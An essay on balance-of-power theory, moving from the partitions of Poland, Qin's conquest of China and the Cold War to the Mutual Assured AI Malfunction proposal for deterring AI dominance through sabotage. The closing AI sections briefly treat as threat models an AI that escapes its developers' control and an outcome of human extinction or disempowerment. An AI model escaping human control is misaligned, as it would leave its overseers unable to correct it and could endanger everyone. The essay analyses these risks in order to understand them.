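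The partitions also spared the great powers a war with one another, though Poland was not at peace. Between 1768 and 1772, Russia lost about 14,000 soldiers in battle against the Confederation of Bar, a league of Polish nobles. Poles fought again in 1792 and 1794. The three powers could not repeat the bargain after 1795 because no Polish territory was left to divide.

### Alliances from 1871 to 1914

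The wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870–71 created a united Italy and a united Germany, which absorbed older states such as the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies and Hanover. According to 1914-1918-online's *Introduction* to the period's alliances, these wars left Austria and France much weaker. France also lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany. After 1871, no two great powers fought each other in Europe until 1914.

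In *Great-power alliance formation, 1871–1914*, a chapter of their 1989 book, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose worked out the value of different coalitions from the requirements of system stability and concluded that the actual alliances of these decades were consistent with their theory. They treated Britain as the balancer, a state that can shift its support from one side to the other, and Germany as the central power, which had to keep potential enemies on several sides from combining. Bismarck, the German chancellor until 1890, is supposed to have followed a rule that fits a coalition model: in a Europe of five great powers, try to be one of three.

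The alliances could ensure that every great power survived without settling what each held. The next chapter, *European conflict resolution, 1875–1914*, treats the remaining disputes as attempts to gain advantage within limits set by survival. The Congress of Berlin in 1878 seems to have worked this way. Russia had defeated the Ottoman Empire and set up a large Bulgarian state. Britain and Austria-Hungary threatened to intervene, and Russia accepted a smaller Bulgaria. Austria-Hungary received the right to occupy Bosnia, and Britain took over the administration of Cyprus. The great powers avoided war with one another, but the threat of war had changed what they held.

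The Ottoman Empire bore much of the loss in this settlement, as Poland had in earlier ones. The political scientist Partha Chatterjee thought that flexible alliances could keep a system stable only if its main powers could grow together at the expense of weaker outsiders. But Niou and colleagues argue that states can also make the necessary adjustments among themselves. Their static model supports this claim, since five states with resources of (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) can all survive even when there are no outsiders to take resources from. European history is not a good test of the claim, because the great powers usually did have weaker outsiders to exploit. Hui thinks that competition became harsher around 1900 as the supply of colonies ran out, which fits Chatterjee's view better.

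In *Summary and conclusions*, Niou and colleagues say they have found empirical and theoretical support for the idea that states can preserve their sovereignty by pursuing narrow national interests. The period from 1871 to 1914 is better evidence of how states chose allies than of why they survived, because every European great power survived it and there are no failures to compare with the successes. Extending the period to 1918 would add the break-up of Austria-Hungary and a war that killed 7.7 million of the great powers' soldiers.

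### China before Qin's rise

China also had a long record of successful balancing. Hui dates the start of the system to 656 BC, when Qi, a northern state, led an alliance against the expanding southern state of Chu. Jin checked Chu again in 632 BC, and the alliances led by Jin and Chu made peace in 546 BC. When Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, Qin helped Chu drive the invaders out. In the fourth century BC, Wei attacked its neighbours, and Qi intervened and decisively defeated it.

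For more than three centuries before Qin's rise, no state in China managed to dominate the others, though major states could still disappear. Yue conquered Wu in 473 BC, and twenty years later three ruling clans divided Jin into Han, Wei and Zhao.

Until 356 BC, Qin was weaker than the other great powers and fought mainly in self-defence. It then began to copy its rivals' reforms and carried them further. The government gave land to every registered man, taxed most of what he produced above subsistence and conscripted him for war. It rewarded soldiers for victories and could punish them with death for desertion or defeat. Local officials extended the court's reach to individual households.

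These reforms let Qin get more soldiers and taxes from its territory, which made it stronger even before it conquered anything. According to Hui's figures, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC. It usually took nearby land first and used that land as a base for the next campaign, which reduced the resources it needed for distant wars.

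### An offer of 600 li

In 312 BC, the two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to leave the alliance. One *li* is about half a kilometre, though historians disagree about whether the offer meant a length or an area. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice. He lost both times, and Qi did not intervene. By the end of the war he had lost two cities and 600 *li* of his own territory.

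Like state 4 in the five-state example, Qin broke up a coalition by offering a transfer to one member. It promised land to Chu but kept nearly all of it. Chu had given up its ally before receiving the land, and nobody could make Qin keep its word. This cannot happen in Niou and Ordeshook's static model, where transfers take place immediately and in full.

Qin's rivals also used much of their strength against the wrong opponent, Qi. Qi had looked like the greater danger since the 340s BC, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288 BC. Qin encouraged the other states to turn against Qi, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. Qin stood out as the main threat only after that, when the state best able to resist it was no longer a great power. Crushing Qi removed the other states' counterweight to Qin, much as weakening the strongest state in the earlier numerical examples could leave the weakest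 one without protection.

### Why the other states failed to stop Qin

Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars of expansion. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin but did not weaken it enough to stop its rise. Meanwhile, Qin's six main targets were attacking one another, and these attacks make up 27 of the 95 wars in this period.

Zhao's experience shows how short-term interests hindered balancing against Qin. In 279 BC Zhao agreed to peace with Qin, which wanted to invade Chu without risking an attack from behind. Qin then attacked Zhao in 262 BC. After two years of fighting without victory, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat. The static model treats each state as a single actor that puts its survival first, but a minister who takes a bribe may benefit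 from his state's defeat.

Concessions did not save anyone either. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they ceded land without fighting. Unlike state 4, they were too weak to determine where the aggressor would stop. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought both available policies led to ruin, because states that submitted to Qin lost their territory piece by piece and states that rescued weak neighbours wore out their armies.

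Qin also killed captured and defeated soldiers in great numbers so that its enemies could not recover. This made Qin relatively stronger even when it gained nothing. Suppose one state holds 120 units of resources and its rivals together hold 180. The state can reach half of the total either by taking 30 units from its rivals or by destroying 60 of theirs, which leaves 120 on each side. The static model leaves out the second method because it assumes that the total is fixed.

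### The last coalition against Qin

By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the system's territory, and Hui judges that its six rivals together could no longer match its strength. This judgement may be too definite, as Hui acknowledges. Ten years later, an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei defeated Qin and drove its army back to the Yellow River.

Qin responded by bribing officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and that was enough to dissolve the alliance. Defending against a state with half of all resources requires every other state to take part, and the other states never formed another effective alliance.

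The adviser Li Si warned Qin's king that if he moved slowly, his enemies might recover and unite again. In 236 BC, Qin switched from gradual expansion to rapid conquest, and it used bribes to prevent a last-minute alliance. It conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, but the old system of states did not return for long. The Han dynasty rebuilt the empire using the central administration that Qin had created.

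### Why Europe did not go the same way

Hui's explanation begins with the weakness of European governments. When France and the Habsburgs fought over Italy from 1494, they hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices instead of building administrations that could tax and conscript their own people. These methods raised armies quickly but ruined their finances. Governments often could not pay their troops, win decisively or hold what they had conquered, so many wars ended with borders close to where they had started, a result Hui describes as a balance of relative weaknesses.

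Prussia and Russia later built stronger administrations, and revolutionary France went further, with universal conscription and a national tax system. Napoleon used these resources to conquer much of Europe. In Hui's view, Napoleon was close by 1810 to setting Europe on China's path to unification.

But Napoleon depended on allies. He invaded Russia in 1812 with 600,000 troops, and his allies supplied half of them. Qin's king raised the same number against Chu from his own population. Yet France, with about 25 million people, may have had more inhabitants than all the Warring States together. Napoleon could not slaughter the armies of states he might soon need as partners, so Prussia and Austria could rebuild their forces and turn on him. Britain also had the money to tempt others away.

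Other scholars explain the difference by geography, weapons or culture. Stephen Van Evera points to Western Europe's mountains and surrounding seas, but Hui replies that China had mountain ranges and great rivers too. Robert Gilpin thinks military advances in China favoured the attacker, but Hui doubts that ancient weapons could have made conquest easier than artillery did. Others argue that a shared culture made China easier to unite, but Europe's states also had much of their culture in common.

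These replies weaken the alternative explanations but do not establish Hui's own. Europe and the Warring States differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Hui also accepts that the same kind of competition can end in either balance or domination, and that it may be impossible to predict which. The comparison is better evidence that balancing can fail than of when it will fail.

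### Did frequent war preserve the European system?

Some wars probably did help prevent one state from dominating Europe. Once Napoleon controlled most of the continent, probably only war could have stopped him, and the coalitions against Louis XIV had a similar purpose. But many of the 15 wars between great powers had little to do with preventing domination. Frederick the Great took Silesia because he wanted the territory, and the war that followed caused 359,000 battle deaths.

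If frequent war by itself protected states, China's states should have fared better than Europe's. China's great powers took part in 256 wars between 656 and 221 BC, or about six per decade, while Europe's took part in fewer than two per decade between 1700 and 1913. The comparison is rough even though Hui follows Levy's rule for which wars to include, because Levy's list counts the Napoleonic Wars as one war.

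The nineteenth century is also evidence that great powers can survive without fighting one another often. Four wars between them began from 1816 to 1913, and none eliminated a great power. A defender of frequent war could say that the threat of a coalition kept everyone in check, but that would mean the threat preserved the great powers, not the fighting. *19th-Century International System* argues that the system changed during the Napoleonic Wars, so the long peace may have depended on more than the old balance of power.

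The table scores each system in two periods. The first column covers great powers only.

| System | Safe from elimination | Holdings safe from forced change | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1700–1815 | Mostly: some came close to elimination, but all survived or recovered | No: Silesia, Napoleon's conquests | No: 11 wars between great powers |
| Europe, 1816–1913 | Yes, as far as the record shows | No: Alsace-Lorraine | Mostly: 4 wars between great powers, in eight of 98 years |
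| China, 656–357 BC | No: Yue conquered Wu | No: repeated conquests | No: 161 wars involving a great power |
| China, 356–221 BC | No: Qin conquered all its rivals | No: repeated conquests | No: 95 wars involving a great power |

Europe's better survival record depends on leaving out lesser states such as Poland, Hanover and the Two Sicilies. Even the great powers that survived could not count on keeping their land. Prussia gained Silesia and large parts of Poland, lost about half its territory in 1807 and became a major power again in 1815.

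It therefore seems that only a few wars preserved the European system and that most just didn't end it. The system survived these wars partly because governments were too weak to exploit their victories, and partly because of accidents such as Elizabeth's death. A state that survived one war was not necessarily safe in the next, so repeated fighting kept putting the system at risk.

### Judging from survivors

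When Qin began its reforms in 356 BC, the Chinese system had existed for about 300 years without any state achieving lasting domination, longer than the period from 1700 to 1914. An observer just before the reforms could have concluded, much as later writers did about Europe, that coalitions would always stop a state that grew too strong.

A list of great powers can create the same false confidence. Prussia enters Levy's list in 1740, after it had become strong, while Poland never appears on it. The weakness that kept Poland off the list in the eighteenth century also made it easy to partition. The survival of the great powers therefore partly reflects the survival of strong states, which is much less surprising than if states in general had tended to survive.

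Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) argue in *The Balance of Power in World History* that because scholars developed balance of power theory to explain modern Europe, European evidence can count against it but cannot confirm that it applies elsewhere. Their book examines eight cases from other systems, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India and Warring States China, and concludes that these cases contradict much of the conventional wisdom. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little et al. 2007), a related article that Hui co-wrote, also looks beyond Europe.

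One state or empire has come to dominate often enough that Europe is not representative of all systems. Hui lists classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient India and the classical Maya alongside China as systems that ended in domination. These examples do not give a reliable rate of failure, because scholars looking for evidence against balance-of-power theory have good reason to study systems that ended in empire, and systems that left few written records are hard to study.

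Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that only a weak form of the theory is consistent with the evidence. In this form, anarchy still makes states care about relative power, but the system as a whole will not necessarily stay balanced. The Chinese record fits this version well. Qin's rivals knew they needed a coalition and formed several, but they could not keep one together long enough.

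## The Cold War: no direct war, but one superpower dissolved

Most of Europe's great powers survived centuries of fighting one another. In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. From 1945 until then, the two countries armed against each other and led rival alliances. Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea, but both governments kept this secret.

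### Was the Cold War stable?

On 8 December 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, three of the Soviet Union's republics, declared that the union no longer existed. No foreign state had conquered it. Mikhail Gorbachev, its president, objected but could not stop the dissolution, and he resigned on 25 December. To be a failure of system stability, the dissolution must have happened against the Soviet Union's will. Whether it did depends on whose will counts, because the union's government wanted to keep the state and the governments of its largest republics did not.

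| Test | Verdict on 1945–1991 |
|---|---|
| System stability | Failed, if the union's government counts as the actor |
| Resource stability | Mostly met between the superpowers, since neither took territory from the other |
| Peace between the superpowers | Met |
| Waltz: the number of great powers does not change in a way that matters | Met until 1991, then disputed |
| Mearsheimer: no wars or major crises | No wars between the superpowers, but several major crises |
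| Deutsch and Singer: no dominant nation, most members survive, no large-scale war | Met until 1991, when one superpower was left |

Waltz changed how he used the word "stability". *Unrest Assured* notes that in 1964 he defined it by both a system's durability and the "peacefulness of adjustment within it". This caused little trouble while the bipolar system was both durable and peaceful. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Waltz (1993) separated the two in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*. He argued that multipolar systems were very stable, because almost nothing short of the Second World War could end them, but prone to war. The bipolar system was less stable and more peaceful.

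Even then, Waltz argued that bipolarity survived in an altered form, because Russia still looked after itself and no new great power had appeared. Yet he also thought that no other country could now hold the United States in check. If a balance of power requires such a check, the balance had failed.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period the "long peace", a phrase that is also ambiguous. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, he meant that the great powers' positions and forms had hardly changed since 1945, not that there was little violence. In that sense the long peace ended in 1991, although the superpowers had not gone to war with each other.

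Mearsheimer attributes the long peace partly to bipolarity. Lebow points out, however, that Morgenthau dated the Cold War from 1947 and bipolarity from the mid-1950s at the earliest. If Morgenthau was right, something other than bipolarity must have kept the peace in the first years of the Cold War.

### Decline without a forced loss

Resource stability allows for what Ordeshook and colleagues call "differences in the vitality of economies", so it is not meant to prevent a decline like the Soviet one. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one throughout the Cold War, and its growth slowed markedly from the 1970s.

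Suppose two states start with 150 units of resources each, a resource-stable distribution, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent. After 20 years they hold about 271 and 183 units. The slower state's share has fallen from a half to two fifths, although it has more resources than before and nobody has taken any from it.

In Niou and Ordeshook's static model, the larger of two states can absorb the smaller as soon as their resources become unequal. Nuclear weapons broke this link between wealth and conquest. A state with a much smaller economy can still destroy its rival's cities if enough of its missiles survive an attack, so the United States could not use its growing economic lead to conquer the Soviet Union.

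The same weapons could not stop the Soviet Union from breaking up from within. Slow growth left the government less to spend on its army, allies and people, and gave Gorbachev a reason to attempt reforms. These reforms let independence movements organise in the republics. Economic weakness alone can't explain the breakup, since North Korea was poorer and survived. The model can't represent this process because its states cannot split.

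### How close did the superpowers come to war?

The superpowers avoided war, but this does not mean that war was unlikely. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while his advisers debated air strikes and an invasion. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) draws on a history by James Blight and David Welch to describe how these advisers reasoned about probabilities. The "hawks" wanted whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the "doves" gave that risk more weight.

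On 27 October, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though the crew's recollections differ. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both governments kept the peace by making concessions under threat.

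The second case arose from a technical error, not a deliberate challenge. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that an American attack would begin with so few missiles and reported the warnings as a false alarm. Reflected sunlight had triggered them.

Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, suggests that without people like Arkhipov and Petrov there might already have been a global nuclear war. He adds that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol. Tegmark may overstate the danger in 1983, because Petrov did not control any missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would then have had to order a launch.

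False alarms were common. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) counts 1,152 of them between 1977 and 1984, or about 12 a month. In November 1979, for example, an operator mistakenly connected a tape of a simulated attack to the North American warning system.

More than a thousand alarms led to no launch, which can be read as evidence that the checks worked. But if each alarm had even one chance in 100,000 of starting a war, together they carried a risk of just over 1 per cent. Some alarms would also have been much riskier than the average, because a false alarm is far more dangerous during a crisis than on a quiet day.

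### Estimates of the yearly risk

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949 and dissolved in 1991, so the two nuclear powers avoided war for 42 years. If the risk of war had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been 96 per cent. The chance falls to 66 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, 43 per cent at 2 per cent and 12 per cent at 5 per cent. The peace is therefore evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

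The best-documented surveys concern the years after the Cold War. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. They also list earlier surveys, including the Lugar Survey of security experts, one described by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project on global catastrophes.

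Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. The table converts all the estimates to a yearly risk. For the 2024 survey, the conversion assumes the risk is the same every year until 2045.

| Estimate | Basis | Event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
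| Lugar Survey, 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by a tenth by 2030 | 0.11% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 0.056% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 0.05% |
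| Rethink Priorities | History, experts and forecasts | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | History, experts and forecasts | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.38% |

The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest. Much of the gap exists because the estimates cover different events, since a single bomb would count as a nuclear attack but might kill far fewer than 10 million people. But the two groups in the 2024 survey answered the same question, and the experts' median was five times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take the lower number seriously, but nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars, and Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for such forecasters' skill comes from questions with horizons of one to six months.

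Small yearly risks also add up. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons*, which reported early results from the 2024 survey, puts the risk at about 0.092 per cent a year. If that risk stayed the same for a century, the cumulative risk would be nearly 9 per cent.

### How often states fight and how many people die

A system can do well on either the frequency of war (how often wars begin) or its severity (how many people wars kill) and badly on the other, and nuclear weapons probably made this more likely. In Fearon's model, the more both sides would lose by fighting, the wider the range of settlements they both prefer to war, so the prospect of a terrible war should make deliberate war rarer. But a war that started anyway, for instance by accident, would be terrible.

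A yearly risk of 0.25 per cent of a war that kills 10 million people amounts to a rough average of 25,000 deaths a year. This is close to the 27,000 or so soldiers a year that Europe's great powers lost in their wars with one another from 1700 to 1913. However, the European figure leaves out civilians and comes from a world with far fewer people. Ten million is also the survey's minimum. If the war killed 100 million people, the average would be 250,000 deaths a year.

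This average is almost impossible to see in the historical record. Eighteenth-century governments saw wars often enough to learn how much harm they did. Under nuclear deterrence, most decades will pass without any deaths from nuclear war, even if the expected number is high.

The Korean and Vietnam wars each killed more than a million people, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan may have too. In each, one superpower sent its own troops while the other armed their opponents. None of these counts as a war between the superpowers. If China counts as a great power, however, the Korean War was a war between great powers, because Chinese and American armies fought each other. The period was not peaceful by any definition for Koreans, Vietnamese and Afghans, and South Vietnam ceased to exist as a state after the North conquered it in 1975.

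Some theorists argue that nuclear deterrence encouraged these wars, because each superpower could intervene abroad with some confidence that the other would not escalate. This is hard to test because many of the conflicts grew out of civil wars and the end of colonial rule, and some would probably have happened anyway.

### Must the loss of an actor be violent?

The theory of preventive war gives two reasons to expect a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but they never fought one. The first arose before the Soviet Union had a usable nuclear arsenal. According to The American Interest's *Danger Falling Powers* (2018), some American strategists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for attacking before it got one. The American government did not attack. The second arose in the 1980s, when Soviet leaders could see their country falling behind. But a war with the United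 States would have brought nuclear retaliation, so it could not have saved the Soviet Union, and the Soviet arsenal already protected the country from invasion.

The Soviet leaders' aims also mattered. Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war, and the failure of realism*, treats the end of the Cold War as evidence against the view that anarchy determines how states behave. He argues that leaders who feared the consequences of anarchy deliberately changed their conduct to escape it, and that states can get out of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. The leaders in Niou and Ordeshook's model always want more resources, so they would not have given up Eastern Europe as Gorbachev did in 1989.

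Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, replies to such critics that a change in the number of great powers is a change within the system, which remains anarchic. He is right about anarchy, but this doesn't explain why the Soviet Union gave up its empire. Lebow's argument is stronger on that point.

The Soviet Union's dissolution in 1991 proves that a great power can disappear without a great-power war, but it is weaker evidence that this is usual. The Soviet Union broke up along the borders of existing republics with their own governments, and no rival was trying to absorb it. Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and seat on the UN Security Council, so the strongest part of the old state remained a major power. A state that expects a rival to take everything has much more reason to fight.

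The breakup was not entirely peaceful either. Soviet troops killed civilians in Baku in 1990 and in Vilnius in 1991, and wars followed in Nagorno-Karabakh, Tajikistan and Chechnya. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders that Russia, the United States and Britain signed in 1994. Nobody could force Russia to honor those assurances, and it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

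## Threatening sabotage to prevent an AI monopoly

In the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, known as mutual assured destruction, either superpower could retaliate against an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar standoff for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to disable the AI projects of any rival that tried to use AI to dominate the others.

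Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when their paper appeared. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to develop it might gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state could reassure its rivals, defines this as a state's ability to get what it wants "across all levers of power" and to stay in that position indefinitely. Such a state would be a predominant actor and could then make itself a singleton.

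### From detection to sabotage

The mechanism has four steps:

1. A state discovers, for instance through espionage, that a rival is making a bid for AI dominance.
2. It judges that the rival has crossed a red line between ordinary uses of AI and a bid for dominance. An obvious candidate for this line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors faster than any other state can follow.
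3. It responds on an escalation ladder, which runs from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, at the top, physical attacks on data centres.
4. The rival expects this response and therefore does not make the bid.

A state has reason to act against a rival's AI project whether or not the rival can control the AI. A rival that keeps control may be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and an AI that escapes control may endanger every country.

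Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already face this threat, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They say they are not advocating attacks. To make the standoff safer, they recommend that states explain their escalation ladders to one another, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting inspectors, perhaps with the help of AI, check each state's projects.

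*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that readers had confused. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or carry out sabotage. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under this threat, and that people should try to bring that about. Someone could accept the first claim and still think governments should try to escape the standoff.

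### Which goal does it serve?

MAIM is meant to preserve system stability by stopping any state from becoming strong enough to eliminate the others. It doesn't guarantee any state its present share of AI capability, and one state could slowly overtake another without provoking an attack. If the threat of sabotage always works, the states also remain at peace, much as the superpowers did. If it sometimes fails, they sabotage one another's projects and accept some risk of war in order to survive.

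MAIM resembles the preventive action in Niou and Ordeshook's growth model, except that a single weaker state can stop the strongest if AI projects are easier to damage than to defend. The weaker state does not need to hold a coalition together, which Qin's rivals failed to do. But because one state can act alone, a mistake by one government is enough to start a conflict.

### When would a state strike?

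A state that weighs only its own gains and losses will strike if *pL* > *C* + *eW*, where *p* is the chance that its rival becomes dominant, *L* its losses from that dominance, *C* its direct losses from striking, *e* the chance that the strike leads to war and *W* its losses from that war.

Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival became dominant. If it strikes, it loses 2 units and has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which it would lose another 80, so the expected loss from war is 8. The total expected loss from striking is 10, so the state strikes if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 10 per cent. If the strike works only half the time, it prevents only half of the expected loss from the rival's dominance, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

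| Chance that the strike works | Chance that it leads to war | Loss if the rival becomes dominant | The state strikes if the chance of dominance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 20% |
| 100% | 40% | 100 | 34% |
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 68% |
| 100% | 10% | 20 | 50% |

In the last row, the state would lose less because it expects a dominant rival to treat it fairly well. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses ways to create that expectation by making "trampling", its term for a dominant state threatening another country's survival, seem less likely. These include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, and rules on who may use the most powerful systems. As with other promises under anarchy, nobody could enforce these measures once the state that adopted them was dominant.

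Every number in the table is also a government's guess. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match or exceed human abilities, might tempt states to go to war, and develop a framework of the variables that affect the risk. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It also points out an awkward choice for advisers. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may make them readier to attack, but failing to convince them will leave them unprepared.

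### Red lines and hidden projects

Nuclear tests are easy to recognise, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and the same data centres can serve customers and train new models. Suppose a state will strike when the chance of its rival's dominance reaches 20 per cent. The rival advances in small steps, none of which is worth a war by itself, and plans to stop before the threshold. If it estimates the chance at 12 per cent when the other state estimates it at 21, it will be attacked while believing it is still below the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones and make their readiness to respond known in advance. That would reduce misunderstandings about policy, but two governments that agree on the red line may still disagree about whether a project has crossed it.

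States may also have trouble detecting the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Satellite images can show large data centres but not better algorithms.

Deterrence requires a state to expect punishment if it races and safety if it does not, and poor visibility affects both expectations. Suppose a leading state gains 50 units if it races and nobody strikes, and loses 100 if it races and its rival strikes the project. If it holds back, it gains nothing, but it would still lose 60 if its rival struck by mistake. The rival loses 50 if the leader becomes dominant. If the rival strikes, it loses 10, which includes the risk of war, and the strike always works.

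If the rival can see what the leader is doing, it strikes when the leader races and waits when the leader holds back. The leader therefore holds back, and neither attacks. If the rival cannot see, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When the rival waits, the leader does better to race, which gives the rival a reason to strike. When the rival strikes, the leader does better to hold back, which removes that reason.

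The online essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a similar complaint. It argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player wants to change strategy, and that its uncertainty encourages miscalculation. The first claim is too strong in general, because every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players can choose at random. In this example's equilibrium, the leader races 20 per cent of the time and the rival strikes about 56 per cent of the time. That is hardly reassuring, since four in five strikes hit a state that was not racing.

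Inspections would move the states towards the peaceful version of the game, which makes them the most important stabilising measure. They are also the hardest to get, because an inspector who learns enough to rule out a bid for dominance may also learn how to copy or sabotage the project.

### Can sabotage do enough damage?

The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author works at RAND, calls MAIM useful and thought-provoking but argues that its basic threat isn't credible, because neither country can do enough damage without nuclear weapons. A threat to use them would be hard to believe. If a nuclear strike makes a state's own destruction nearly certain, striking would be about as bad for it as the dominance it fears.

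Sabotage is harder when a project's computing is spread across many data centres. If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one data centre, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of disabling all ten in a group of ten. But a project left with one site out of ten would go much more slowly, so even an incomplete strike might gain a rival several months. Whether that is enough depends on what the rival can do in that time.

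*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising. It doubts that deterrence could permanently halt AI progress, but thinks it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. The paper also warns of military escalation. If states learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, their rivals will have no milder option than threatening missile attacks, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

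### Strike now or wait?

The prospect of better defences can also make a state attack before it knows whether the danger is real. Suppose that it puts the chance of a rival's dominance at 15 per cent today. In a year it will revise that estimate to either 75 per cent, with a probability of one in five, or zero. The state would lose 100 units if the rival became dominant and 10 in total if it carried out a strike.

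A strike today prevents an expected loss of 15 units, so it is worth a net 5. If a strike would still be certain to work next year, waiting is worth 13, because the state would attack only if the danger proved real. But if the rival will have hardened its project so well that only one strike in five would succeed, waiting is worth just 1. The state is then better off attacking today, even though the project will be harmless in four cases out of five.

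This can happen even if neither government is reckless. An escalation ladder that both sides understand might keep such an attack from growing into a war, but it would not remove the reason for attacking early. An agreement to leave some projects open to sabotage might remove that reason, if states were willing to accept it.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, starts from the view that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a working system of deterrence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments could choose not to threaten one another, but a weaker one to the RAND essay, because a state that cannot carry out its threat may be left with no deterrent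 and a very strong rival.

### What happens without an agreement

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper from December of that year, assumes that states create no international mechanism to prevent dangerous AI development. It concentrates on rapid progress, in which AI systems automate most AI research and provide great military power. The state with the best AI researcher then improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing. Superpowers respond by racing for a decisive advantage, and if AI can provide one, the race ends in one of three ways:

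- One superpower achieves permanent global dominance. System stability fails, since the others survive only if the winner lets them.
- A superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, and a highly destructive war follows. Peace fails, and system stability may fail too.
- The leader loses control of its AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. No state survives in any useful sense.

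The attack becomes likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide it, because the laggards then learn that they have one last chance to act. The paper therefore treats visibility as a cause of war, while Hendrycks and colleagues want more visibility to support deterrence. Both views can be right, because early and continuous inspection may discourage a bid for dominance, while suddenly discovering that a rival is about to succeed may provoke an attack.

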